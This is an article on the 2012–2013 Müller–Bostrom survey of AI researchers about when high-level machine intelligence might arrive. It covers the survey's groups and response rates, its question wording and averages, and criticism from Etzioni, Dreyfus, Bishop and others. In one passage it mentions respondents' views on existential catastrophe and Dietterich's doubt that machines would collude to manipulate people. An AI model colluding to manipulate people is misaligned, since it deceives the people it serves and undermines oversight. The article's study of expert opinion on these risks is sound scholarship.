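# The 2012–2013 Müller–Bostrom survey on high-level machine intelligence and its critics

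## The survey, its authors and its terms

The Müller–Bostrom survey is a short questionnaire about the future of artificial intelligence (AI). Vincent C. Müller and Nick Bostrom, two philosophers at the University of Oxford, sent it to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 responses. The median estimate was an even chance that machines able to do most human jobs would exist by 2040–2050. On average, respondents put the probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome for humanity at about one in three.

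Müller and Bostrom gave the full account of the survey in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), but Bostrom had already used its figures in his bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014). In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni objected to Bostrom's reliance on such surveys and published his own survey of Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that Etzioni's results were entirely consistent with the ones Bostrom cited. People still argue about the survey, partly over its numbers and partly over what a survey of experts can show in a field with such a poor record of prediction.

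### The authors and their institute

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. It brought together philosophers, mathematicians, economists and computer scientists to work on large questions about the future of civilisation. For its first few years it had only three salaried researchers besides the director, and its early work dealt largely with the ethics of human enhancement. It turned to AI around 2010, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of the institute's researchers. Bostrom had started a book on existential risk in 2009, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*. People at an institute conference in January 2011 could already read an early manuscript of the book, well before the survey.

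Müller taught philosophy at Anatolia College in Thessaloniki, where he organised a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI in October 2011. He joined the Oxford institute through its Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, which began that year with Bostrom as director. Sandberg gives Müller much of the credit for the institute's AI conferences. Two of the survey's four groups consisted of people who had attended meetings that Müller or the institute organised or hosted.

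The Future of Humanity Institute listed the survey among its key papers on AI safety. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and later declined to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

### What they wanted to find out

Müller and Bostrom noted that some people worried highly capable machines might arrive within a few decades and bring serious risks, while others ignored the subject or treated it as science fiction. They wanted to know how expert opinion was distributed on the probability of such machines by a given date, the speed of further progress, and the risks. In their invitation to the most-cited AI authors, they said the results would go into Bostrom's book and asked people to respond "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise futile or misguided.

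Near the end of the chapter, Müller and Bostrom stress that their aim was to "gauge the perception", not to get well-founded predictions, and they advise readers to take the results with some grains of salt. They had reason to be careful because, as they note in their introduction, predictions about AI have often been inaccurate and tend to land about 25 years ahead no matter when one asks.

The survey's stated aim was to study experts' perceptions, and this determines which criticisms matter most. A forecast can fail even if every expert answers honestly and understands the question, because the experts may not know. Müller and Bostrom conceded this in advance, so the complaint that nobody can predict AI mostly repeats their own warning. A study of perception can fail if the respondents do not resemble the people whose views it is meant to capture, or if they read the questions in different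 ways. Objections of that kind bear directly on what Müller and Bostrom were trying to do.

Müller and Bostrom went beyond reporting what experts believe. In the chapter's closing paragraph, they reason that experts expect superintelligence in a few decades and think it quite possibly bad for humanity, and that this "should be reason enough to do research" on its impact. This assumes that expert opinion is at least weak evidence about what will happen. They then offer a more modest argument that does not depend on the survey's figures. They know of no compelling reason to think that AI progress will stop, or that superintelligent systems will be good for humanity.

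Sandberg takes a similar view in retrospect. He writes that the main finding from the institute's surveys is the lack of consensus, and that there is good reason to doubt expert views as forecasts, individually or in aggregate. He still thinks the field's attitudes may be worth recording, and adds that later surveys have typically found shorter and shorter timelines. Müller and Bostrom phrased their questions so that readers could compare the answers with those from earlier polls, the oldest from 1972.

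### From questionnaire to publication

The authors approached their four groups one after another over about half a year, and the publications followed over a much longer period.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2012 | Date on the questionnaire |
| November 2012 | Mailing to participants in the 2011 Thessaloniki conference (the PT-AI group) |
| December 2012 | Mailing to participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (the AGI group), about ten days after the meetings |
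| April 2013 | Mailing to members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence (the EETN group) |
| May 2013 | Mailing to the 100 most-cited living AI authors (the TOP100 group) |
| September 2013 | Second conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, in Oxford, where the audience gave the authors feedback |
| July 2014 | *Superintelligence* appears in Britain; an open version of the questionnaire is online |
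| August 2014 | Short version of the paper in the newsletter *AI Matters* |
| June 2016 | Full chapter in a volume that Müller edited |
| September 2016 | Etzioni's article in *MIT Technology Review* |
| November 2016 | Etzioni's response to the reply by Dafoe and Russell |
| August 2025 | The chapter goes up on the preprint server arXiv |

The opinions are easy to misdate because the full chapter appeared long after the mailings. The chapter is dated 2016, but every respondent answered in 2013 or earlier. When Etzioni published his own survey in September 2016, he was comparing new answers with ones about three years old. The opinions became even easier to misdate in 2025, when Müller and Bostrom posted the same chapter to arXiv with the same figures and no new data.

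Müller and Bostrom made the details available before 2016. In the short version they pointed to a preprint of the full paper, and they put the anonymised raw data on a website. They also ran an open questionnaire, *Questionnaire* (2014), to learn how the general public saw these matters and how that view changed. Anyone could fill it in, and its answers are not part of the 170.

### High-level machine intelligence and superintelligence

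The central term is high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, which Müller and Bostrom defined as a machine able to do "most human professions" no worse than "a typical human" does. The definition concerns what a machine can do, not whether it thinks as people do or has experiences. This is a much lower standard than outdoing the best surgeon or mathematician. Müller and Bostrom thought such a machine would very likely pass the classic Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in a typed conversation. Later surveys have kept the term but changed its definition, so their dates for HLMI may not refer to the same event.

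Superintelligence is a much higher standard than HLMI. In his book, Bostrom tentatively defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". The survey's question described something slightly different, machine intelligence that greatly surpasses every human in most professions, and didn't use the word "superintelligence". A machine that drafts contracts as well as a typical lawyer meets the HLMI standard for that profession, but to count towards superintelligence it would have to draft them far better than any lawyer.

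One possible route from HLMI to superintelligence is an intelligence explosion, an idea the statistician I. J. Good set out in 1965. Designing machines takes intelligence, so if people can build a machine about as capable as they are, it should be able to help design a better one, which could design one better still, and so on. Whether this process would accelerate depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last. Müller and Bostrom asked their respondents only how probable superintelligence would be within two years of HLMI and within thirty years of it. Someone who expected slow, steady progress through ordinary human research could give a high probability for thirty years without believing in an explosion.

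The last of these terms, "existential catastrophe", appears in the question about outcomes, which asked respondents to divide 100% among five options running from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". Müller and Bostrom added the term in brackets after "extremely bad". In his 2013 paper *Existential Risk*, Bostrom counts a risk as existential if it could cause the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently destroy most of that life's potential. An existential catastrophe occurs when such a risk comes true. Extinction is the obvious case, but a world in which people survived with no prospect of ever recovering what they had lost would also qualify. A war that killed a billion people would not qualify if civilisation later recovered.

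### Years, probabilities and averages

Müller and Bostrom asked each respondent to name the years by which there would be a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that HLMI existed. Respondents could also tick "never" for any of the three.

A respondent who writes 2025, 2045 and 2090 thinks there is a 10% chance that HLMI will exist by 2025, a 40% chance that it will arrive between 2025 and 2045, a 40% chance that it will arrive between 2045 and 2090, and a 10% chance that it will arrive later or never. The spread between the years shows how uncertain the respondent is. The 50% year means that the respondent thinks HLMI is as likely as not to exist by 2045, not that they predict it will arrive in that year.

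The survey's date figures thus involve two different layers of uncertainty. Each respondent is unsure, and the respondents also differ from one another. To sum up the differences between them, the authors used two kinds of average. The median is the middle answer when all the answers stand in order. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number. Suppose that five people give these 50% years:

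2030, 2035, 2040, 2060, 2400

The median of the five answers is 2040, and the mean is 2113, later than four of them. If the last person changes their answer to 5000, the latest year the questionnaire allowed, the mean rises to 2633 and the median stays the same. No answer could lower the mean by as much, since the earliest year allowed was 2012. The real answers show the same pattern on a smaller scale. For all groups pooled without weighting, the median 50% year was 2040 and the mean was 2081. The headline figure of "2040–2050" is Müller and Bostrom's summary of the medians, which were 2040 for the pooled answers and for the AGI group, and 2048 or 2050 for each of the other groups.

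In the abstract of the short version, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2014), Müller and Bostrom wrote of "an agreement among experts" about these dates. For the full chapter, they changed this to the "median estimate of respondents". The calculation supports only the second phrase, because any set of answers has a median, even when the respondents disagree widely.

The one-in-three figure for a bad outcome is a mean, not a median. One practical reason to use means is that each respondent's five shares add up to 100%, so the means do too, apart from rounding, whereas the medians may not. But the figure can be misread as a share of people. In the *Annotated Table of Contents* (2014) of *AI Matters*, the editors reported that nearly one third of the experts surveyed had strong concerns about the impact on humanity. The survey's 31% is the average probability that respondents gave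 to a bad or extremely bad outcome. Five respondents who answered 0%, 0%, 5%, 50% and 100% would have a mean of 31%, and so would five who all answered 31%.

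## Who was asked and who answered

Müller and Bostrom sent their survey to everyone on four existing lists of people. None of the lists was a random sample of AI researchers, so how well the answers represent expert opinion depends on who was on each list and who replied.

In three of the groups, each person received an email with a personal link to an online form. Those who had not responded got a reminder after ten days and a final one ten days later. The form accepted answers only through these links, so it was very unlikely that uninvited people could take part. For the Greek association, Müller and Bostrom had to use a mailing list instead.

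### The four groups

The PT-AI group consisted of the 88 participants in Müller's conference in Thessaloniki in October 2011. Bostrom was an invited speaker, and the PT-AI conference website lists his Oxford programme among the sponsors. Müller and Bostrom describe the participants as mostly interested in theory, mostly not engaged in technical work, and often critical of large claims for easy progress in AI. In *Report for "The Reasoner"*, Müller (2011) recalled that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus warned at the outset of a "first step fallacy", the belief that because the first step towards AI succeeded, the remaining steps lie straight ahead. Bostrom spoke about the consequences of coming superintelligence.

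The invitation reached this group more than a year after the conference, and 43 of the 88 people answered, or 49%. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives the rate as 43%, apparently confusing the count with the percentage. About 15 of the 88 had come for a workshop on philosophy and the web, and a number of them did not answer. If none of the workshop participants answered, the response rate among the others was 59%.

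The AGI group came from two linked conferences in Oxford in December 2012. AGI-12 was for people trying to build artificial general intelligence, and AGI-Impacts dealt with the effects and risks of such systems. Müller and Bostrom hosted AGI-12 and organised AGI-Impacts. They say the vast majority of participants do technical work, but describe them as committed to the view that AI research should return from technical details to general intelligence. PhilEvents' *5th Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-12)* presents human-level AI, and ultimately more, as the participants' "common goal", so someone who thought it was centuries away would have had little reason to attend. Müller's *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (2014), an editorial on AGI-Impacts, reports that people in this community think existing approaches are in principle sufficient to reach human-level AI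 in the foreseeable future.

Müller and Bostrom announced the poll at the Oxford meeting and sent it out about ten days later. Bostrom had given a keynote called "The Superintelligence Control Problem" on the opening day, so many respondents had probably recently heard him speak on the subject of the survey's later questions. Of the 111 people on the list, 72 answered, or 65%, the highest rate of the four groups. The size of the audience is uncertain, though. Müller's editorial puts attendance at the main AGI meeting at about 150, which would make the response rate 48%.

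The EETN group was the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, a professional body that admits only published researchers. Müller and Bostrom could not obtain members' individual addresses, so they sent the request and reminders to the association's mailing list. It had about 250 members, of whom 26 (10%) answered. Without personal links, Müller and Bostrom could not tell who had replied and so could not approach the rest. Among other complaints, Etzioni later objected to the survey's use of Greek data.

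Müller and Bostrom drew the TOP100 group from Microsoft Academic Search, a database of scholarly papers, using its ranking of AI authors by citations over all years. They replaced authors who had died with the next names on the list and searched the web for professional email addresses. This ranking favours long careers, and they describe the group as senior and older than the average academic, with the United States strongly represented. Most of the group work in technical AI. Of the 100 people selected, 29 answered the survey.

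### What the 170 responses consist of

The response rates differed so much that the pool of answers looks quite unlike the list of people invited.

| Group | Invited | Responses | Response rate | Share of all invited | Share of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 16% | 25% |
| AGI | 111 | 72 | 65% | 20% | 42% |
| EETN | about 250 | 26 | 10% | 46% | 15% |
| TOP100 | 100 | 29 | 29% | 18% | 17% |
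| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 100% | 100% |

The AGI group made up a fifth of the people invited but more than two fifths of the responses. The Greek association made up almost half of the people invited and 15% of the responses. The two conference groups, drawn from meetings that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, together supplied 115 of the 170 responses (68%). Müller and Bostrom's explanation is that the conference participants knew who was writing to them, while most people in the other two groups had probably never heard of the authors.

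The pooled result weights every response equally, so the AGI group, as the largest, influences it most. This group also gave the earliest dates and the highest probability of an existential catastrophe, so its size affects both of the survey's best-known figures.

Most respondents were computer scientists, although two philosophers ran the survey, partly among people they had met at conferences. Computer science was the home discipline of 107 respondents (63%), and philosophy of 20 (12%). On a scale from 0 to 9, respondents rated their own expertise in technical AI work at 6.26 on average, and their expertise on the survey's questions at 5.85. Because these are self-assessments, a computer scientist with a high rating may still work far from mainstream AI research.

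The 170 responses came from fewer than 170 people, because several people belonged to more than one group. Müller and Bostrom sent each of these people the questionnaire only once but counted the answer in all of that person's groups. Aaron Sloman, an AI researcher and philosopher at Birmingham, for example, was an invited speaker in Thessaloniki and gave a tutorial at AGI-12. If someone in his position answered, the pooled result includes that answer twice. The total of 549 invitations also counts some people more than once, because it is the sum of the four lists.

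Double counting gives extra weight in the pooled result to people who belong to more than one group. It does not affect the figures for a single group, where each person appears once. A member of the Greek association who had also attended the Thessaloniki conference would have received both a personal link and the message to the mailing list, and the authors could not have matched the two.

A reader with the raw data could at least weight the groups equally, but by 2026 the web page meant to hold the data, PT-AI's *ai polls*, contained only a reference to the chapter.

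### The people who stayed silent

Of the 549 invitations, 379 went unanswered. A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who didn't respond hold different opinions from those who did. If the 71 members of the TOP100 group who didn't respond thought much as the 29 respondents did, the median for all 100 would be about the same.

People who think high-level machine intelligence is very unlikely, or a confused idea, may not want to answer a survey about when it will arrive. Dreyfus, who had published a book-length critique of AI in 1972, is the clearest case. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire", he told Müller and Bostrom. He added that talk of imminent superintelligence ignored the failure of all work in AI, and that the exercise was a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom print his refusal with his permission and call it characteristic.

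One answer from Dreyfus would hardly have changed the median of a group with 43 responses. But if many others declined for the same reason, the survey missed a good share of the latest dates and "never" answers, and its median is too early.

To measure bias from non-response, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the PT-AI group and 17 from the TOP100 group, and pressed them by personal email to answer, explaining the purpose. They left out the AGI group because it already seemed biased in the opposite direction, and the Greek association because they did not know which members had answered. Three of the 28 responded, one from PT-AI and two from TOP100.

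Müller and Bostrom report these late answers only as differences from the results they already had. The two from the TOP100 group were 25 years earlier than the group's median year for a 50% chance of HLMI, 2050, and 47 years earlier than its mean, 2072. Both differences give 2025, so these two respondents expected HLMI much sooner than their colleagues.

The PT-AI answer is harder to recover. It was 9 years before the group's mean of 2092, which gives 2083, but 55 years after the group's median of 2048, which gives 2103. These two years conflict, so there must be a mistake or a change in the underlying figures. Either way, this respondent's 50% year was at least 35 years after the group's median.

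Müller and Bostrom say they found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected a later arrival of HLMI, but warn that the sample is too small for a confident judgement. Saying there was no support is a little generous. They note that the PT-AI respondent's estimate was earlier than the mean and later than the median, but a few extreme answers had pulled the mean far into the future. This person expected HLMI later than the typical member of the group, which is consistent with the worry.

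The two TOP100 answers are weak evidence for the opposite conclusion. Even if two thirds of the silent authors would have named a year after 2050 for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, two of them picked at random would both name an earlier year about one time in nine. The two who answered were also not really a random sample, because 15 of the 17 people approached in that group did not answer even when pressed. Across all groups, 25 of the 28 people approached did not answer. Someone who shared Dreyfus's opinion of the questionnaire would presumably have ignored the second request too, so the check is subject to the same non-response bias it was meant to measure.

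Of the TOP100 group, 29 replied and 71 did not. Roughly half of the respondents gave a year before 2050 for a 50% chance of HLMI. The share of the whole group who expect a 50% chance before 2050 could therefore be anywhere from about 15%, if all 71 nonrespondents would have named a later year, to about 86% (14.5 + 71 out of 100), if all of them would have named an earlier one.

In general, if a fraction r of a group responds and a fraction p of the respondents hold some view, the share of the whole group that holds it lies between

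r × p and r × p + (1 − r).

If half of a group's respondents held a view, the share of everyone invited who held it could be anywhere from 32% to 68% in the AGI group, 24% to 76% in the PT-AI group and 5% to 95% in the Greek association. The width of each range is the fraction of the group that did not respond.

The ends of these ranges are not realistic, since the 71 researchers who did not answer are unlikely to have all agreed. But a moderate difference between their views and those of the respondents would be enough to change the result. If a quarter of them would have named a year before 2050, compared with half of those who answered, the share for the whole TOP100 group would be 32%, and its median would fall later than 2050. In their letter to the group, Müller and Bostrom had written that the questionnaire would reflect researchers' actual views only "if we get nearly everybody to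 express their opinion", but 29% responded.

### Whether the sample leaned towards optimists

Some respondents criticised the sample in the survey's comment box. J. Mark Bishop of Goldsmiths, University of London, who had served on the programme committee of the Thessaloniki conference, suspected "an over-optimistic bias" unless the sample came from a broad range of engineers and technologists who actually work in AI. His comment appears in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*. He also wrote that he could not seriously imagine a machine reaching the general understanding that most professions together would require, which forced him to answer "never". He later gave Müller and Bostrom detailed comments on drafts of the chapter.

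Müller and Bostrom's chapter contains a defence against Bishop's criticism, although they do not reply to him by name. They chose groups with different outlooks, including one that was often sceptical of AI, and they published each group's results separately. They had also urged people who thought the exercise misguided to respond. Earlier polls had been narrower still. One had 21 respondents from a single AGI conference in 2009, and another had 35 from a conference in 2011.

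This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the authors asked only believers. It is a weaker defence of the pooled result, because the people closest to Bishop's description, the Greek association and the TOP100 authors, account for 55 of the 170 responses. Most of the AGI group also did technical work, but they were hardly a broad selection of the field. A reader who agrees with Bishop can set aside the conference groups and look only at the Greek and TOP100 responses, but those two groups had the lowest response rates.

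Even Bishop's preferred sample might lean towards early dates. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, argues in *Selection bias from optimistic experts* that people who expect fast progress are more likely to go into AI, and more likely still to go into AGI. Sam Freed, a respondent, wrote in the survey's comment box that he wouldn't be in the field of human-like AI if he were not strongly optimistic.

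AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* sorts a collection of public predictions by the predictor's occupation. For predictions made since 2000, the median year for human-level AI was 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers. AI Impacts concedes that some of the gap could reflect real expertise, since AGI researchers may know something others do not. In the Müller–Bostrom survey, the AGI group's median year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was ten years earlier than the TOP100 group's, a smaller gap in the same direction.

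Some sceptics answered the survey, though their comments don't show what proportion of sceptics did. Rolf Pfeifer, like Dreyfus a keynote speaker in Thessaloniki, filled in the form but found it extremely hard to do more than guess. Tom Ziemke, another invited speaker there, complained that most of the questionnaire made sense only for people who believed HLMI was possible. An anonymous respondent wrote that AI would go "nowhere worthy" until researchers took Dreyfus's objections into account.

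The machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, took part in this survey and refused a later one. In a sceptical comment in the Müller–Bostrom survey, he said he did not see what incentive anyone would have to build HLMI with broad powers to act, and he doubted that several such machines would collude to manipulate people. In 2023 AI Impacts invited him to take its survey of AI researchers, but he declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected that some required respondents to assume HLMI would eventually exist. Two of the four main questions in the Müller–Bostrom survey had made the same assumption, and he had still returned the form. A person may therefore answer one survey and refuse another that shares the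 feature he objects to, so it is risky to infer from one survey's refusals who stayed out of another.

Many people also ignore surveys for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told the magazine that she did not answer the 2023 invitation because she generally ignores requests for extra work from strangers. She suspects that such surveys attract people who get less email or want to be heard, and therefore more junior researchers. If she is right, busy senior people, who made up almost all of the TOP100 group, would be the hardest to reach.

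Müller and Bostrom's overall response rate was 31%, compared with 17% for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and 14% for the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents out of about 20,000 people invited. Müller and Bostrom's own conferences account for the difference. Among the 350 people they approached through the Greek association and the citation ranking, 55 (16%) answered.

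## How the questions were worded

The link in the email led to a single web page with one "submit" button. At the top, Müller and Bostrom addressed researchers in AI or the theory of AI and said they wanted to gauge how people in the field saw progress towards its "original goals of intelligent machines". The definition of HLMI and four questions about the future followed.

| Question | What respondents had to judge | How they answered |
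|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which research approaches might contribute the most to HLMI | Ticks in a list of 17 options, as many as they liked |
| 2 | By what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that HLMI exists, if science continues without major negative disruption | For each probability, a year from 2012 to 5000 or "never" |
| 3 | How likely it is, assuming HLMI will exist, that machines greatly surpass any human in most professions within 2 years and within 30 years of it | A percentage for each period |
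| 4 | How positive or negative the overall long-run impact on humanity would be, again assuming HLMI | Percentages for five outcomes, adding up to 100% |

Question 3 has "any human" in the form and "every human" in the body of the chapter, but most readers would take the two to mean the same thing.

Respondents then gave the two self-ratings of expertise and chose their home discipline. After computer science and philosophy, the largest disciplines were psychology or cognitive science, with 14 people, and mathematics or physics, with 10. The chapter contains only the mean ratings, so readers can't tell whether people who rated themselves highly gave different dates from the rest.

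The form ended with a box for comments of up to 250 words. Müller and Bostrom write that a number of the comments were about how hard it is to formulate good questions, and far fewer were about how hard it is to predict.

### Why the authors coined a new term

Müller and Bostrom needed a term for the level of ability at which machines might surpass people or contribute significantly to research. They decided against "human-level intelligence" because they considered it elusive and expected some respondents to resist it. They also avoided existing terms such as "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" (a supposed point after which humans can no longer control technological progress), because these would associate the questionnaire with particular groups or opinions. Instead, they made up a term and defined it by what a machine can do.

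This let people answer without first settling what intelligence is, but it was less successful in keeping the questionnaire neutral. The invitation to the most-cited authors gave the full title of Bostrom's forthcoming book, which includes the word "Dangers", and several respondents wrote about "AGI" anyway in their comments.

Müller and Bostrom did not always keep to the term either. At the end of the chapter, they summarise the answers to question 2 as the dates by which AI systems will "reach overall human ability". AI Impacts notes that, according to Bostrom, the participants were asked about "human-level machine intelligence", the kind of phrase the form was designed to avoid. These descriptions set a higher standard than the definition. A machine that could do 60% of professions and was hopeless at the rest would count as HLMI, but few people would say it had overall human ability.

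The new term also made the survey harder to compare with earlier polls. In 2011 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom had asked an almost identical question about "human-level machine intelligence", and the median estimate for a 50% chance of achieving it was 2050. The pooled median in the new survey was 2040, but the changes in term and respondents could each account for some of the difference.

### What "most human professions" means

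Müller and Bostrom later wrote that it might have been better to specify what they meant by "most", and whether they meant most professions or the professions most working people do. If ten of an economy's 100 professions (such as driving, cleaning and cooking) employed 60% of all workers, a program that could do 55 of the smaller, desk-based professions would be HLMI on the first reading but not on the second.

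The phrase "a typical human" was also ambiguous. One expert wrote that they could not say what a typical human is, though they eventually agreed to respond. Taken literally, the phrase sets a very low bar for surgery or tax law, which a typical human cannot practise at all. The sensible reading is "a typical member of the profession", but respondents had to infer this themselves.

The most probing comments that PT-AI published were about whether HLMI has to be one general machine. An anonymous respondent asked whether a system built for a single profession would qualify, or whether it had to be able to learn professions from human-style education. If specialised systems counted, the respondent thought the target might already have been reached. That would depend on how finely one divides human work, since "scientist" could be one profession or several hundred.

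Bishop drew a similar distinction. He wrote that someone might expect machines to master several tightly specified professions by a certain year without accepting that they could master most professions at once. He thought that adding up small independent systems would not be enough, because human abilities that look separate have to come together in one person. Another respondent thought the definition was too easy to satisfy, because a combination of narrow techniques, including something like IBM's question-answering system Watson for medical diagnosis and legal work, might meet it without being generally intelligent.

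The definition contains a partial answer, because its wording is "one that can carry out most human professions", and a thousand separate programs are not one machine. A single product that bundled them might be, but Müller and Bostrom could reasonably reply that they chose to define HLMI by performance, regardless of how the machine worked. That defence works for question 2 but is weaker for question 3, about the step to superintelligence, because a bundle of narrow programs might do most people's jobs and still be of little use for designing better machines.

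Suppose a researcher expects separate programs to match typical practitioners in more than half of all professions by 2035, but doesn't expect a single system that can work in most professions until 2080. Her answer for a 50% chance of HLMI could be either year, depending on how she reads the definition. Two researchers with the same expectations could therefore give answers 45 years apart. Researchers who gave the same year, such as 2050, might also be expecting different things.

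Later evidence suggests that effects of this size are realistic. In their 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues used a stricter definition of HLMI and put two similar questions to different respondents. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 50% date for full automation of all occupations was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so one would expect the two dates to be close. But only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the occupation question came after questions about specific jobs. The 69-year gap can't be carried over to the Müller–Bostrom survey, but it shows how much researchers' forecasts can differ between questions that look nearly equivalent.

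Rolf Pfeifer objected that new professions appear continuously and that the whole landscape of professions will have changed by the time something like HLMI exists, if it ever does. The simplest defence is to read "most human professions" as most of those that existed when the respondent filled in the form. The definition doesn't specify this, and the choice matters if people move into work that machines do badly. A machine that could do 60% of the professions of 2012 might be able to do only 40% of those of 2050.

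The definition also left unclear whether HLMI needed a body. Caspar Bowden asked if it assumed android robots, since software could plausibly be an ordinary accountant, doctor or lawyer, but obviously not a tennis player. Argyris Dentsoras supposed that HLMI should cover physical as well as mental activities. Another respondent took the phrase about surpassing human performance to refer to problem-solving and communication.

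### What the questions took for granted

Tom Ziemke found it odd that questions 3 and 4 forced non-believers to assume HLMI would exist, and thought this would make the answers very difficult to interpret. There is a good reason to ask in this way, because people can have views about what would follow from an event they think unlikely. An engineer can say what would happen if a dam broke without expecting it to break. But someone who considers HLMI impossible has nothing to go on. In probability theory, the chance of A given B is

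P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B),

which has no value when P(B) is zero.

As Bishop's comment shows, the same doubts forced him to answer "never" to question 2 and "zero" to question 3. A zero on question 3 should mean that superintelligence would not follow within the stated time even if HLMI existed, but from Bishop it would mean that HLMI could not exist. Anyone averaging the answers would treat the two meanings alike. Respondents with such doubts could not answer zero throughout question 4, because its five percentages had to add up to 100.

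Richard Sutton, a leading reinforcement learning researcher, accused the questioners of "naïveté". He said they seemed to assume that human performance means the performance of people without technological help, treated the impact on humanity as a single thing, and did not say "compared to what" in question 4.

His first point implies that the standard in the definition changes over time. If accountants' software keeps improving, a typical accountant of 2040 will be harder to match than one of 2012. On the question about the impact on humanity, the options "on balance good" and "on balance bad" at least let respondents weigh gains against losses, but they had to choose the weights themselves. One anonymous respondent described a possible future in which a few owners of the technology are extremely rich and the majority make do with very little. Two people with this same forecast could still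 answer differently because their values led them to disagree about whether it was bad on balance.

The missing comparison matters most for the middle options. Stephen Muggleton, another respondent, wrote that the many long-term challenges to human existence "require all the intelligence we can engineer". He was in effect comparing a future with HLMI to a dangerous future without it. Someone who compares the same future with life today could easily rate it lower. Sutton's objection applies much less to the figure for existential catastrophe, because human extinction would be a disaster by either comparison.

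Question 2 fixed the probabilities and asked for years, which may have affected the dates considerably, though none of the published comments objects to it. Grace and colleagues gave half of their respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities. A 50% chance of HLMI was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second's. Nobody knows which format comes closer to what researchers think, and the effect may have been different in 2012. If it ran in the same direction, Müller and Bostrom's format produced earlier dates than fixed years would have.

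### The research approaches people chose

Müller and Bostrom put the question about research approaches first to make respondents think about what HLMI would involve before estimating when it would arrive, and to see whether people who favoured different approaches would give different dates. They found no relevant correlations between approaches and dates. They could not test whether the first question influenced the dates, because everyone received the same form.

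| Approach | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Algorithms drawn from neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Embodied systems | 34.9% |
| Methods that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Evolutionary methods | 29.0% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Unlisted methods that someone already knows | 23.7% |
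| Logic-based methods | 21.3% |
| Algorithmic complexity theory | 20.7% |
| None, now or ever | 17.8% |
| Swarm intelligence | 13.6% |
| Robotics | 4.1% |
| Bayesian networks | 2.6% |

The shares add up to about 470%, so the average respondent ticked between four and five boxes. No single approach was chosen by a majority. Müller and Bostrom call the list an eclectic mix and say the particular options do not matter much. Some respondents found the list awkward. One wanted a box for machine learning in general instead of neural networks specifically, and another wanted to choose a combination of logic, swarms and evolution.

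The groups differed significantly on only one option, whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain's structure into software in enough detail to reproduce what the brain does. In the AGI group 46% ticked this option and in the TOP100 group nobody did, so the pooled figure of 29% doesn't represent either group.

Several of the approaches on the list have since driven much of the progress in AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names computing power, better algorithms and data as the three inputs to this progress. Most leading general-purpose models use the transformer, a type of neural network. The computing power to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Since early 2025, more of the gains have come from further training after the initial stage and from extra computation while a model is in use.

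Researchers still disagree about how much better algorithms have contributed to AI progress. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes advances in frontier models mainly to more training compute. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), two changes could account for most of the algorithmic gains between 2017 and 2023: the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes bring larger gains as computing power grows.

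AI itself, which was not one of the options in 2012, now contributes as well. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, examines how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

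Respondents to the survey ticked cognitive science, cognitive architectures and neuroscience most often, none of which is among the three inputs in the safety report. Neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets came fourth, fifth and sixth. The respondents were mediocre forecasters of method, although they were naming contributions to HLMI, not to the next decade of progress.

### "No method" and "never"

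The final option on the list was "No method will ever contribute to this aim", and 17.8% of responses included it. Anyone who literally believed this should also have answered "never" to question 2. But only 7 responses (4.1%) gave "never" for a 50% chance of HLMI, and only 2 gave it for a 10% chance.

The percentages for question 1 are consistent with 169 responses, so 17.8% is 30 people. At least 23 of those 30 did not choose "never" when asked about a 50% chance of HLMI. What they meant matters because the share of respondents who rejected HLMI altogether could be 4% or 18%, depending on which question one trusts.

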